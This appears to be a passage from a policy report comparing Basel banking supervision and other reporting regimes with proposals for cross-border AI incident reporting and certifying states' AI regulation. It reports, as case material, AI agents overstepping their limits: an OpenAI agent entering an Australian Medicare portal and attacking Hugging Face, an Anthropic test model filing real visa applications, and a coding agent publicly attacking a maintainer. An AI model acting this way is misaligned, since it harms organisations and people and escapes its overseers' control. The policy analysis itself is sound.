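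The next problem was capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. A bank that lends $100 and has $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors are in danger. Capital is expensive, so a country that requires less of it gives its banks an advantage over foreign competitors, and other countries are tempted to lower their requirements too. In the early 1980s, the Latin American debt crisis made supervisors worry that the largest banks had too little capital.

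American and British regulators agreed on a common approach in January 1987. This put pressure on other countries, because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. In July 1988 the Committee published what is now called Basel I, which required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Almost every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it, including many that had no seat on the Committee.

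The Concordat failed in the case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which supervisors in several countries closed in July 1991 over an enormous fraud. BCCI had its holding company in Luxembourg, a major subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and its management in London, so for most of its existence no single supervisor saw the whole group. Its closure also caught British and Japanese banks in the middle of currency trades, as Herstatt's had 17 years earlier.

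A year later the Committee turned parts of the Concordat into minimum standards:

- A capable home supervisor must oversee the whole international group.
- A bank needs the consent of both its home and its host supervisor to open an office abroad.
- The home supervisor must be able to get information from the bank's foreign offices.
- If a host supervisor finds that any of these conditions is not met, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

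The last standard made the others somewhat enforceable. The United States had already passed a similar law in December 1991, which generally required a foreign bank to show that its home authority supervised it as a whole before it could open a branch. Like the American aviation ratings, the law enforced a standard by restricting access to the American market.

In 2008 the banks of all the major economies were in trouble at once. The G20, a group of large economies, both rich and developing, became the main forum for the response. In April 2009 its leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate financial regulators, replacing a weaker body. The Basel Committee agreed on new standards, Basel III, in December 2010. They require banks to hold more and better-quality capital, and enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

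The Committee added the final parts of Basel III in December 2017. Large banks had been using their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and supervisors were worried by how much the results varied between banks. A new "output floor" limits how much these models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's risk-weighted assets can be no lower than 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

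| Failure | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Herstatt, June 1974 | The Basel Committee first meets, February 1975 | 8 months |
| Herstatt, June 1974 | CLS Bank makes currency trades safer, September 2002 | 28 years |
| BCCI, July 1991 | Minimum standards, July 1992 | 12 months |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Basel III, December 2010 | 27 months |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Final parts of Basel III, December 2017 | 9 years |

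Supervisors could quickly agree on who should do what, but changing how banks operated took much longer. CLS Bank, which large banks founded under pressure from central banks, settles both halves of a currency trade at the same moment, so neither side can pay without being paid. This method is simple in principle, but it needed payment systems in different time zones to be open at the same time.

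### How standards without legal force work

The Committee's decisions "have no legal force", as it repeats in the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The FSB's decisions aren't binding either, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). The standards take effect in four steps:

1. Supervisors from the member jurisdictions draft a standard and consult banks, and a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses it.
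2. Each member writes the standard into its own law or regulations for its internationally active banks. It may be stricter but has promised not to be weaker.
3. The Committee publishes a dashboard that shows which members have adopted each standard.
4. A team of peer reviewers compares each member's rules with the standard and publishes a report with a grade.

In December 2025, for example, reviewers found British rules on stable funding and large loans "largely compliant", one notch below the top grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). The reviews have changed some national rules. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that reviewers had found 98 flaws in members' versions of Basel III and that regulators had addressed most of them. Some members initially resisted the reviews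 as too mechanical, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*. Reviewers also found that some of the standards were ambiguous.

The Committee cannot fine anyone for a bad grade, so any consequences must come from elsewhere. Lenders may charge a bank more if they doubt its home country's rules, and a host supervisor can refuse it a licence. Both threats are serious for a small country's bank that wants to open in New York, but much weaker against the largest jurisdictions. In December 2014, reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but no major host country shut out Europe's banks.

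The Basel system therefore reaches the fourth level of coordination, checks with consequences, for some countries but hardly for others. Reaching it at all is remarkable, because no government is legally obliged to adopt the standards.

### A surcharge that regulators set in advance

A very large bank does more damage when it fails than a small one does, so Basel III requires the largest banks to hold extra capital. Supervisors score each bank on its size, its links to other financial firms, its cross-border business, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, planning requirements and a capital surcharge.

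A bank with a score from 130 to 229 must hold a capital surcharge of 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and a bank with a score from 230 to 329 must hold 1.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, moving from 229 to 230 adds $5 billion to the requirement. No minister has to decide during a crisis whether the bank has become dangerous, and the bank can see the requirement coming years ahead.

But banks can avoid crossing a known threshold by shrinking some of their business shortly before supervisors measure it and expanding again afterwards. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) adopted measures against this "window dressing" and began consulting on changes to the scoring method.

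Legislators already use fixed thresholds for AI, such as the 10^26 computing operations in California's SB 53. A developer could similarly train a model with slightly less computing power. (The EU also sets thresholds for reporting technology incidents in finance, in a law called DORA, which the next section covers.)

### Late and uneven adoption

Basel Committee members were supposed to apply the final parts of Basel III from 1 January 2023. The Committee (2025) reported that by the end of September 2025, the output floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, but the new rules on trading risks were in effect in only about 40%. According to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, only about a third had put all the revised rules into effect, and Turkey and India had none fully in force. In March 2026 the Committee's governing body said that about 75% of members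 had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly.

The United States is the most important laggard. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, and in 2024 suggested a smaller increase of 9% for the largest. In March 2026 they dropped the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, as R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that the new plan had no deadline, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare. On 1 December 2026, almost nine years after the Committee published the standards, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, testified that the rules would be final shortly, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel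 III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that she gave no date.

Delay by one member encourages delay by others. In February 2025, Canada's regulator indefinitely paused further increases in its output floor, citing uncertainty about when other jurisdictions would act, according to Investment Executive. It promised Canadian banks at least two years' notice before resuming the increases. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier East and West example, except that everyone can see who is defecting. Seeing it has not been enough to stop it, because the other members have no good way to punish the United States.

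In its October 2025 review, the FSB reported broader concerns that commitment to agreed reforms "may not be as strong as it once was" (quoted in Investment Executive's *Reform laggards leave markets at risk*). A second review, in October 2026, found obstacles both in national legal systems and in how the FSB draws up recommendations. It suggested improvements in six areas, such as setting clearer priorities (FinWave Japan's *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証* (2026)). Memories of 2008 were fading, but in August 2026 Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that markets were still vulnerable to a disorderly correction.

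### Who decides when a bank fails

Common standards are supposed to make bank failures less frequent. When a large bank does fail, national governments still decide what happens to it, and each has a reason to protect its own taxpayers and depositors.

In September 2008, American officials hoped that the British bank Barclays would buy Lehman Brothers, a large New York investment bank. Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's debts, and the British regulator would not waive this requirement, partly because Britain might have ended up with the losses. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Its London subsidiary had routinely sent spare cash to its parent in New York and depended on getting money back, so it failed the same day. Courts and administrators in many countries then spent years working out which part of Lehman owed what to whom.

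In 2011 the FSB adopted standards for resolution, the regulators' term for closing or restructuring a failing bank. Home and host authorities now jointly prepare a resolution plan for each of the largest banks. Progress in applying the standards has been "evident but uneven", according to the FSB's 2025 report, which PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report* summarises.

Such a plan existed for Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, when its customers lost confidence in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had prepared it with American and British regulators but chose not to use it, fearing that it could start a wider panic. Instead, they used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS over a weekend. The Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds, while shareholders, who normally take losses first, received about 3 billion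 francs. The next day, European and British authorities assured investors that they would make shareholders take losses before such bondholders.

The takeover prevented a disorderly collapse and may well have been the best choice available, but years of joint planning had not given the host authorities a say in the final decision. Foreign users would probably have no say either if an AI system had to be shut down quickly, just as they had none when the US government took two American models offline in June 2026.

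### Rules written by the rich

The Committee could work quickly and informally partly because it was small. As late as March 2001, its members came from only thirteen countries, all of them rich (Basel Committee, 2001). By then far more countries had adopted its standards, since they had little choice if they wanted foreign lenders and host supervisors to trust their banks.

The Committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including China, India and Brazil. But most poorer countries still have no seat, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that they had little influence on the reforms after 2008, even though the crisis had reached them too. An AI committee that began with the main developer states would have the same defect, because it would leave out affected states such as Australia, which was also not among the Committee's thirteen member countries in 2001.

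### Would this work for AI?

The greatest attraction of the Basel route is that a few authorities can start without waiting for a treaty. The United States and Britain moved first on capital in 1987, and others followed. Supervisors can also revise a standard when it turns out to be wrong, which would be useful for a technology that changes as fast as AI. (Some people have proposed a body like the FSB for AI, which a later section examines.)

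The Basel Committee also includes the United States and China, and its timetable has one set of reviews of the two countries due in the second quarter of 2027. Reviewers compare national rules with the agreed standard and do not need to publish any bank's secrets. Reviewers of AI rules could likewise examine each country's laws without seeing model weights, which China does not want outsiders to inspect. This would be a start, though it would not show whether companies obey those laws.

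The conditions are less favourable in other ways. The 2008 crisis hurt all the major economies at once, so their governments wanted the same thing, whereas the Medicare intrusion hurt one country, and only slightly. A bank failure usually does much of its damage at home, where depositors lose access to their money and taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue. This gives a home state a strong reason to supervise its banks, even if it does not care about harm to foreigners. A developer state has less reason to control an agent whose victims are all abroad.

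Bank supervisors could also license banks, inspect them, demand their accounts and close them before common standards existed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no comparable powers over AI companies. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving AI safety institutes formal crisis-response powers before a crisis happens. Without such domestic powers, members of an AI committee could agree on a standard and then be unable to apply it.

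Finally, the Basel standards concern something supervisors can express as a number. A capital ratio is imperfect, and many investors stopped trusting banks' reported ratios during the 2008 crisis, but everyone can say what 8% means. Researchers have no comparable number for how likely an agent is to break into a website. Agreeing on a poor measure could be worse than having none. Before 2008, the Basel rules allowed banks to hold very little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, and banks in many countries made the same mistake at the same time.

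## Proposals for reporting AI incidents between states

Governments can warn each other about AI incidents without a common measure of risk like a bank's capital ratio, but they need five other things. In the Medicare portal intrusion, each of the five was missing or failed:

- a definition of an incident, so that both sides recognise one (Services Australia handled OpenAI's email as an ordinary report of a software flaw)
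- data that someone holds and looks at (OpenAI had records of the agent's run, but up to eight weeks passed before its security team documented the entry)
- a trigger, which is a test that decides when whoever holds the data must report (no law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone)
- a recipient who can act (the email went to an inbox for tips from the public)
- a deadline (OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the entry)

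Each part is of little use without the others. A 24-hour deadline achieves nothing if nobody reads the logs.

Getting data is the hardest part for anyone outside the companies. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the escalation criteria mentioned in earlier sections. It finds that public databases depend mostly on news reports. The OECD's automated monitor takes one to four days to process an event, and the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, usually adds entries weeks or months after the event. More than a third of recent incidents have no known developer, so nobody can check whether they share a cause.

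### Triggers in public health and finance

Many of the criteria come from other fields that have had to decide which events other countries should hear about. The International Health Regulations, in force in their present form since 2007, have two triggers. A country must always notify the WHO of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

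1. Is the event serious?
2. Is it unusual?
3. Could it spread internationally?
4. Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

For example, if several people in one city fall ill with a severe pneumonia that doctors cannot identify, the event is serious and unusual, so the government must report it even before it knows the cause. The list makes reporting faster for known dangers, and the questions cover new diseases.

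The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) relies on numbers instead. It applies to banks and other financial firms, which must report a "major" failure of their technology. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a failure is major if it affects a critical service and meets thresholds such as these:

- it affects more than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000
- it lasts more than 24 hours
- it affects two or more EU member states
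- it costs more than €100,000

DORA also requires firms to check every month whether small failures caused by the same fault over the previous six months add up to a major incident. Suppose a fault stops a bank's payment app for nine hours in January and costs €40,000, which is below the thresholds. The same fault returns in March and May. Together the three failures last 27 hours and cost €120,000, so the bank must treat them as one major incident.

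These thresholds work because a bank knows how many of its clients lost service. If someone steals a model's weights, the company doesn't know what the thief is doing with them, so it couldn't tell until much later whether the theft had met a threshold based on damage.

The most useful precedent for deadlines is NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A staged rule like this one or the nuclear convention's would have let OpenAI send Australia a short warning and investigate afterwards.

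### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues combine these ideas into eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order until one determines whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. Escalation means mobilising an international response, and an alert means sharing information or offering support. A discarded incident is handled by national authorities or not at all.

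| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If no, discard. If unclear, continue while gathering evidence |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Always yes, because the framework excludes no field |
| 3 | Has there been expert-level AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or loss of the developer's control? | If yes, escalate immediately |
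| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If yes, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm in any category reached level 4 or 5 of a five-level severity scale? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Does spread across borders call for international coordination? | If yes, escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | If yes, escalate |
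| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | If yes to both, alert. Otherwise discard |

The third criterion works like the WHO's list of four diseases, and the fourth like DORA's rule on repeated failures. The fourth counts incidents together if they happen within a time window that depends on the kind of root cause they share. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data, 60 days for similar uses of different systems, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, which takes the longest to notice.

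The fifth criterion covers ten categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, and harm to privacy and democratic norms. Level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. An incident below level 4 can still escalate under the sixth criterion if it has done confirmed harm in at least two jurisdictions, or if it is still spreading across a border and another country has to act to stop it.

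For the seventh, assessors estimate how much of the situation before the incident can never be restored, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. They can seldom know this early on, so they use the worst estimate that fits the first reports and lower it later if the facts allow. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision may do permanent damage and its effects are uncertain, keeping the option to decide differently later has a value of its own. Similarly, a government can cancel an unnecessary response, but may be too late to start one it wrongly ruled out.

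### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten real cases and to variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale | Escalate |
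| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign with AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| The Pravda network, linked to Russian intelligence, planted disinformation online for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database open that contained about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
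| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada | Discard |

Five cases were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on events with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. The Moltbook case shows why the eighth criterion is useful. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and reported the problem, so little harm followed. But criminals could have used the tokens to take over agents that had permission to spend money.

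The results depend on several debatable judgements, though. The framework excludes no field, yet the test excluded the Israeli case as military. That case would otherwise have received the highest severity score and presumably have escalated. The paper also explains the Grok result in two ways. In one passage, the images together pass the severity threshold. In another, they stay at level 3 in every category, and the case escalates only because the harm crossed borders. The outcome is the same either way, but the discrepancy suggests that two assessors could disagree about how severe the same incident was.

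In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier closed the killer's account over violent conversations. It now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court that accuse it of failing to warn police, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). Gomez and colleagues discard the case because, in their view, AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. But they also use it as their example of a developer that sees a warning sign without seeing the harm that follows, which is the problem they want reporting rules to address.

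The test found where the criteria fail, as it was designed to do. It cannot measure how often the criteria would raise false alarms, because all ten cases were notable enough for researchers to know about them.

### What the test revealed about current rules

The most serious flaw Gomez and colleagues find in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 is that most of the laws' reporting triggers require confirmed harm. A developer can detect the theft of its model's weights but usually cannot tell whether the stolen copy later helps to injure anyone, while government agencies might see the injury but not the theft. The paper argues for reporting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

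The Hugging Face break-in supports this criticism. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

A second flaw is that both laws treat each incident separately. A single fake image from Grok might rate level 2 or 3, but the paper rates millions of them together at level 4 or 5. Neither law has anything like DORA's six-month window for counting incidents with the same cause together, so many small harms may never become reportable.

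Some thresholds are also too legalistic to apply quickly. One of the AI Act's tests is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer who discovers a problem cannot decide whether it meets that test, and a lawyer might need weeks. Regulators could prepare measurable substitutes in advance, such as the number of people whose private data a system has exposed.

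### The Medicare portal, criterion by criterion

Gomez and colleagues published their framework in April 2026, two months before an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal, so the intrusion is a fair test of it. The result depends on who assesses the intrusion and when. The table compares what Services Australia knew on 19 June, what someone reading OpenAI's records could have known that day, and what was known in late September.

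| Criterion | Services Australia, 19 June | OpenAI's records, 19 June | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | No incident noticed | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Not assessed | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Not assessed | Unclear | Probably not |
| 4. Pattern | Not assessed | No known match | Yes, with Hugging Face and others |
| 5. Severe harm | Not assessed | No | No for the portal alone, arguable for the group |
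| 6. Spread across borders | Not assessed | Yes, while the agent was active | Yes for the group |
| Outcome | None | At least an alert | Escalate as a group |

The third criterion covers a developer that lacks "confirmed ability" to intervene in its system, but it is unclear whether that ability includes noticing when to intervene. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any time, but nobody there knew that there was anything to stop. If the ability does include noticing, the incident met the criterion and should have escalated immediately. This ambiguity is a weakness that the paper also criticises in the AI Act.

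On 19 June, the agent was operating across a border and only OpenAI could stop it. Under the sixth criterion, this means escalation for Australia, because containment required action abroad. The United States needed no action abroad to contain the agent, so the result there would be an alert, or escalation if copying non-public data counts as irreversible harm.

By late September the agent's run was long over. Taken alone, the intrusion had done slight harm in one country, so it would meet the eighth criterion and lead to an alert if the agent had come close to something severe, such as patient records. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any, and the framework would discard the case unless the flaw could have given access to them. The intrusion escalates only when grouped with other incidents, because OpenAI's agents had by then harmed organisations in several countries.

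OpenAI could have reached that conclusion much earlier. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare entry, and the company had known for at least three weeks that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American firm. The two intrusions happened about four weeks apart and did harm in two jurisdictions. Read literally, the criteria for escalation were met by that date, 29 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Only OpenAI could have made the connection, because nobody else knew about both intrusions.

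The time windows cause another problem if assessors count back from the day they make the assessment. The intrusion was 97 days old when the Australian prime minister announced it, so it had already fallen outside even the 90-day window. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that windows can expire before evidence emerges that links older incidents. Counting from the date of each incident, no matter when somebody discovers it, would solve most of this problem.

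The answers also show why the criteria would not have helped Australia unless OpenAI had a duty to apply them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, suggests working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident, and placing the trigger at a point that observer can see. For the Medicare intrusion, the observer is OpenAI. For a pattern across several companies, it is a central body, because each developer can reliably match only incidents that involve its own technology. Even a central body with every developer's data would miss some campaigns. Most of the Russian influence operation left no meaningful trace in any AI company's systems, and it was uncovered by intelligence agencies and journalists.

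### Proposals for who should warn whom

An assessor who has criteria for when to send a warning also needs somewhere to send it. The most ambitious proposal comes from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. In May 2026 it published *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, which proposes six pillars for such infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center. The Future Society describes the aim as an internationally distributed system in which governments, multilateral bodies and the leading AI companies jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. Caio Machado, who co-wrote the report, also worked on the escalation framework, so the two proposals fit together well but are not independent.

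In its wider work on incidents, The Future Society advocates common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and coordinated response. A common framework would have specified what OpenAI should put in its email, and an early warning system would have given the company a better place to send it than an inbox for public tips. Coordinated response is harder because it requires people who can act. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) states in one heading that response capacity "exists on paper only".

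Governments could assess where they lack the capacity to respond to AI incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, all 196 member states report every year on 15 capacities, such as disease surveillance, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar self-assessment for AI, since nobody can establish during an incident whether a country has the staff to deal with it.

A much smaller proposal came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, wrote it after President Trump's visit to Beijing and before the two governments agreed in September to open a channel. Their design fills in many of the details that the governments have not made public:

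- Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
- The channel carries technical facts about incidents, such as malfunctions, thefts by third parties and loss of control. It is not for accusations, intelligence or attacks that are clearly the work of either state.
- Using it is voluntary and creates no enforceable commitments.
- Officials use it regularly for routine exchanges, so that it works in an emergency.
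- Civilian agencies run it. On the American side these could be the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and on the Chinese side the foreign ministry and the internet regulator.

The last two points address the poor record of existing hotlines. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. A channel that civilian technicians use regularly might hold up better in a political crisis, but it could still fail.

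The design would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, even if Australia had been a member. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An agent that reads some files on a statistics server doesn't qualify. This definition reserves the channel for emergencies, but it leaves out the small incidents that could reveal a pattern before a large one occurs.

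The United States has since taken a different approach to who should be in charge. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents with their models at once. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If the process works, the United States will have more information to share with China than it does now. But the reports would go first to a military department, the kind of institution Karson and Koh want to keep out of the channel.

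Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has proposed a voluntary pilot for states outside the two leading powers to share reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, starting with shared categories and secure reporting (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Finland and Norway said that talks between experts would follow, but set no timetable.

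| Proposal | Members | Duty | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Governments, multilateral bodies and leading AI companies | Common reporting and a coordinated response | Early warning | Secure information sharing |
| Karson and Koh | The United States and China | None, since use is voluntary | Faster than diplomatic cables and existing hotlines | Technical facts only |
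| Singapore's pilot | Any willing state, with Finland and Norway in talks | None, since use is voluntary | No timetable for starting | Secure reporting |

The two voluntary proposals would create a contact channel, the second level of coordination, although regular reporting through Singapore's pilot could lead to closer coordination. The Future Society's proposal would reach the third level, agreed duties, if governments made reporting compulsory. The US-China design is the easiest to set up and has the right members for a crisis between the two countries. Singapore's pilot includes smaller states, but no country that hosts a leading developer has joined the talks so far, so its members could mainly report the incidents that affect them, not the causes.

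These proposals could be combined. The United States and China could keep a private line for emergencies and promise to warn any third country that an incident may affect, much as the 1986 notification convention requires a state to do after a nuclear accident. That promise would have helped Australia more than membership in a forum without the United States.

### Hidden incidents, exposed weaknesses and false alarms

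Companies and governments may hide what they are supposed to report. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators.

Some companies report incidents voluntarily. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website because the practice form it was supposed to use had failed to load. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself informed the government. But under a voluntary system, most reports come from the companies most willing to disclose. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour mandatory reporting, since developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

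A duty to report works better if other people might reveal the incident anyway. Suppose four independent sources, such as the victim, an outside evaluator, a cyber agency and a whistleblower, each have a 20% chance of exposing a concealed incident. The chance that at least one does is 59%. In the earlier example of East and West, if the probability of detection rises from 20% to 59%, a government prefers to cooperate once it values next year 46% as much as this year, down from 71%. Protecting people who report, as aviation does, would also make more sources willing to speak.

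These proposals help little when no developer is in a position to report the incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that published such a model would have no logs of the attack. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting on open models and agents. Such reporting would have to rely on victims and researchers.

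Reports can also expose weaknesses to rivals. If a state warns others that an AI agent has found a flaw in widely used software, a hostile recipient could exploit the flaw before others have repaired their systems. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls might reveal how the developer trains it.

Most of this risk comes from details that a first warning does not need. The victim needs to know which of its systems an agent entered and how, but other governments may only need to know that a certain kind of agent is breaking into a certain kind of server. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers share categories of incidents and trends in their frequency, which reveals little about any model. Karson and Koh would similarly limit what is shared to technical facts, so neither side has to say who it suspects or how it found out. Speed and secrecy still conflict when many organisations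 run the same vulnerable software and all need the details at once. Cybersecurity agencies already face this problem, and reporting AI incidents would make it more common.

Finally, officials may ignore warnings if they receive too many. Suppose companies report 1,000 incidents a year, of which ten are serious. Criteria that catch nine of the ten but wrongly flag 5% of the rest would produce about 59 warnings, of which only 15% would concern serious incidents. Stricter criteria that catch seven and wrongly flag 1% would produce about 17 warnings, of which 41% would concern serious incidents, but they would miss three of the ten instead of one.

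The sixth criterion in the framework of Gomez and colleagues is probably too sensitive. It escalates any confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions, with no minimum severity. Read literally, it would require international mobilisation over a chatbot that cost one customer in Belgium and another in France a few euros each. Requiring at least level 3, "substantial" harm, would exclude most such cases. It might also exclude the Medicare intrusion, which would then qualify only under the near-miss criterion or on the combined harm of the whole group.

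For continuing harms, the paper proposes an approach used by banks, which lose money to fraud every day but raise the alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania could serve as a baseline. If regulators set the tolerance at 0.1%, or about 700,000 people if the number of users stayed the same, they would receive a warning when the share reached that level, rather than every week. They would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. They would also have to decide how much harm to tolerate, which the companies now decide for themselves.

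## Proposals for common safety standards and their enforcement

Even a government that receives every warning on time cannot make a foreign company run its tests more safely. That requires a standard the developer state has accepted, someone to check whether that state complies, and a consequence if it doesn't. Most proposals are vaguer about the consequence than about the standard or the checks.

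### Certifying states instead of companies

The main exception is a plan by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They want states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify how well a state regulates AI rather than certify companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
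2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
3. The IAIO examines the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and then certifies the state or refuses.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to those states.

The plan resembles aviation, where ICAO audits states, and large markets can shut out airlines from countries that fail. It also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body that puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

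Trager and colleagues leave the standards open but sketch a system of licences. A company would need a licence to train a model with more than about 10^24 computing operations, or to release one. It would also need a licence for the company itself, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. The computing threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53, and they expected regulators to adjust it over time. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. More recently, in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing, as Stanciuc reported.

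Licensing AI development would cover cases that product rules miss. OpenAI never sold the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so Australia had no product to ban. Under this plan, the United States would have had to supervise how OpenAI trained and ran such agents, and could have lost its certificate if it failed to do so.

The plan also limits what foreigners learn about a company's models, because the IAIO would mostly examine the regulator. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish violations itself. Outside monitoring might make such a state more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to a lift company's, which people trust more than a notice from the building's owner.

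Assessing a whole jurisdiction is feasible in principle. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades jurisdictions in tiers from S (the best) to D. For AI agents, a jurisdiction reaches tier B by adopting policies specific to agents, but tier A also requires regulatory action. Other criteria cover cross-border enforcement, such as whether a jurisdiction has joined an AI-related investigation with another country since 2024. Criteria like these show whether a regulator has acted, but the IAIO would also have to judge whether companies behave better as a result, which is much harder.

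### What happens when a state refuses

Suppose three states, Alba, Brava and Cora, all have AI companies. Alba and Brava are certified. Cora refuses certification because meeting the standard would cost its companies $4 billion a year. Those companies earn $3 billion a year in each of the other two states.

If only Alba bans Cora's AI, Cora loses $3 billion but saves $4 billion by not joining, so it keeps refusing. If Brava bans it too, Cora loses $6 billion to save $4 billion and would do better to join.

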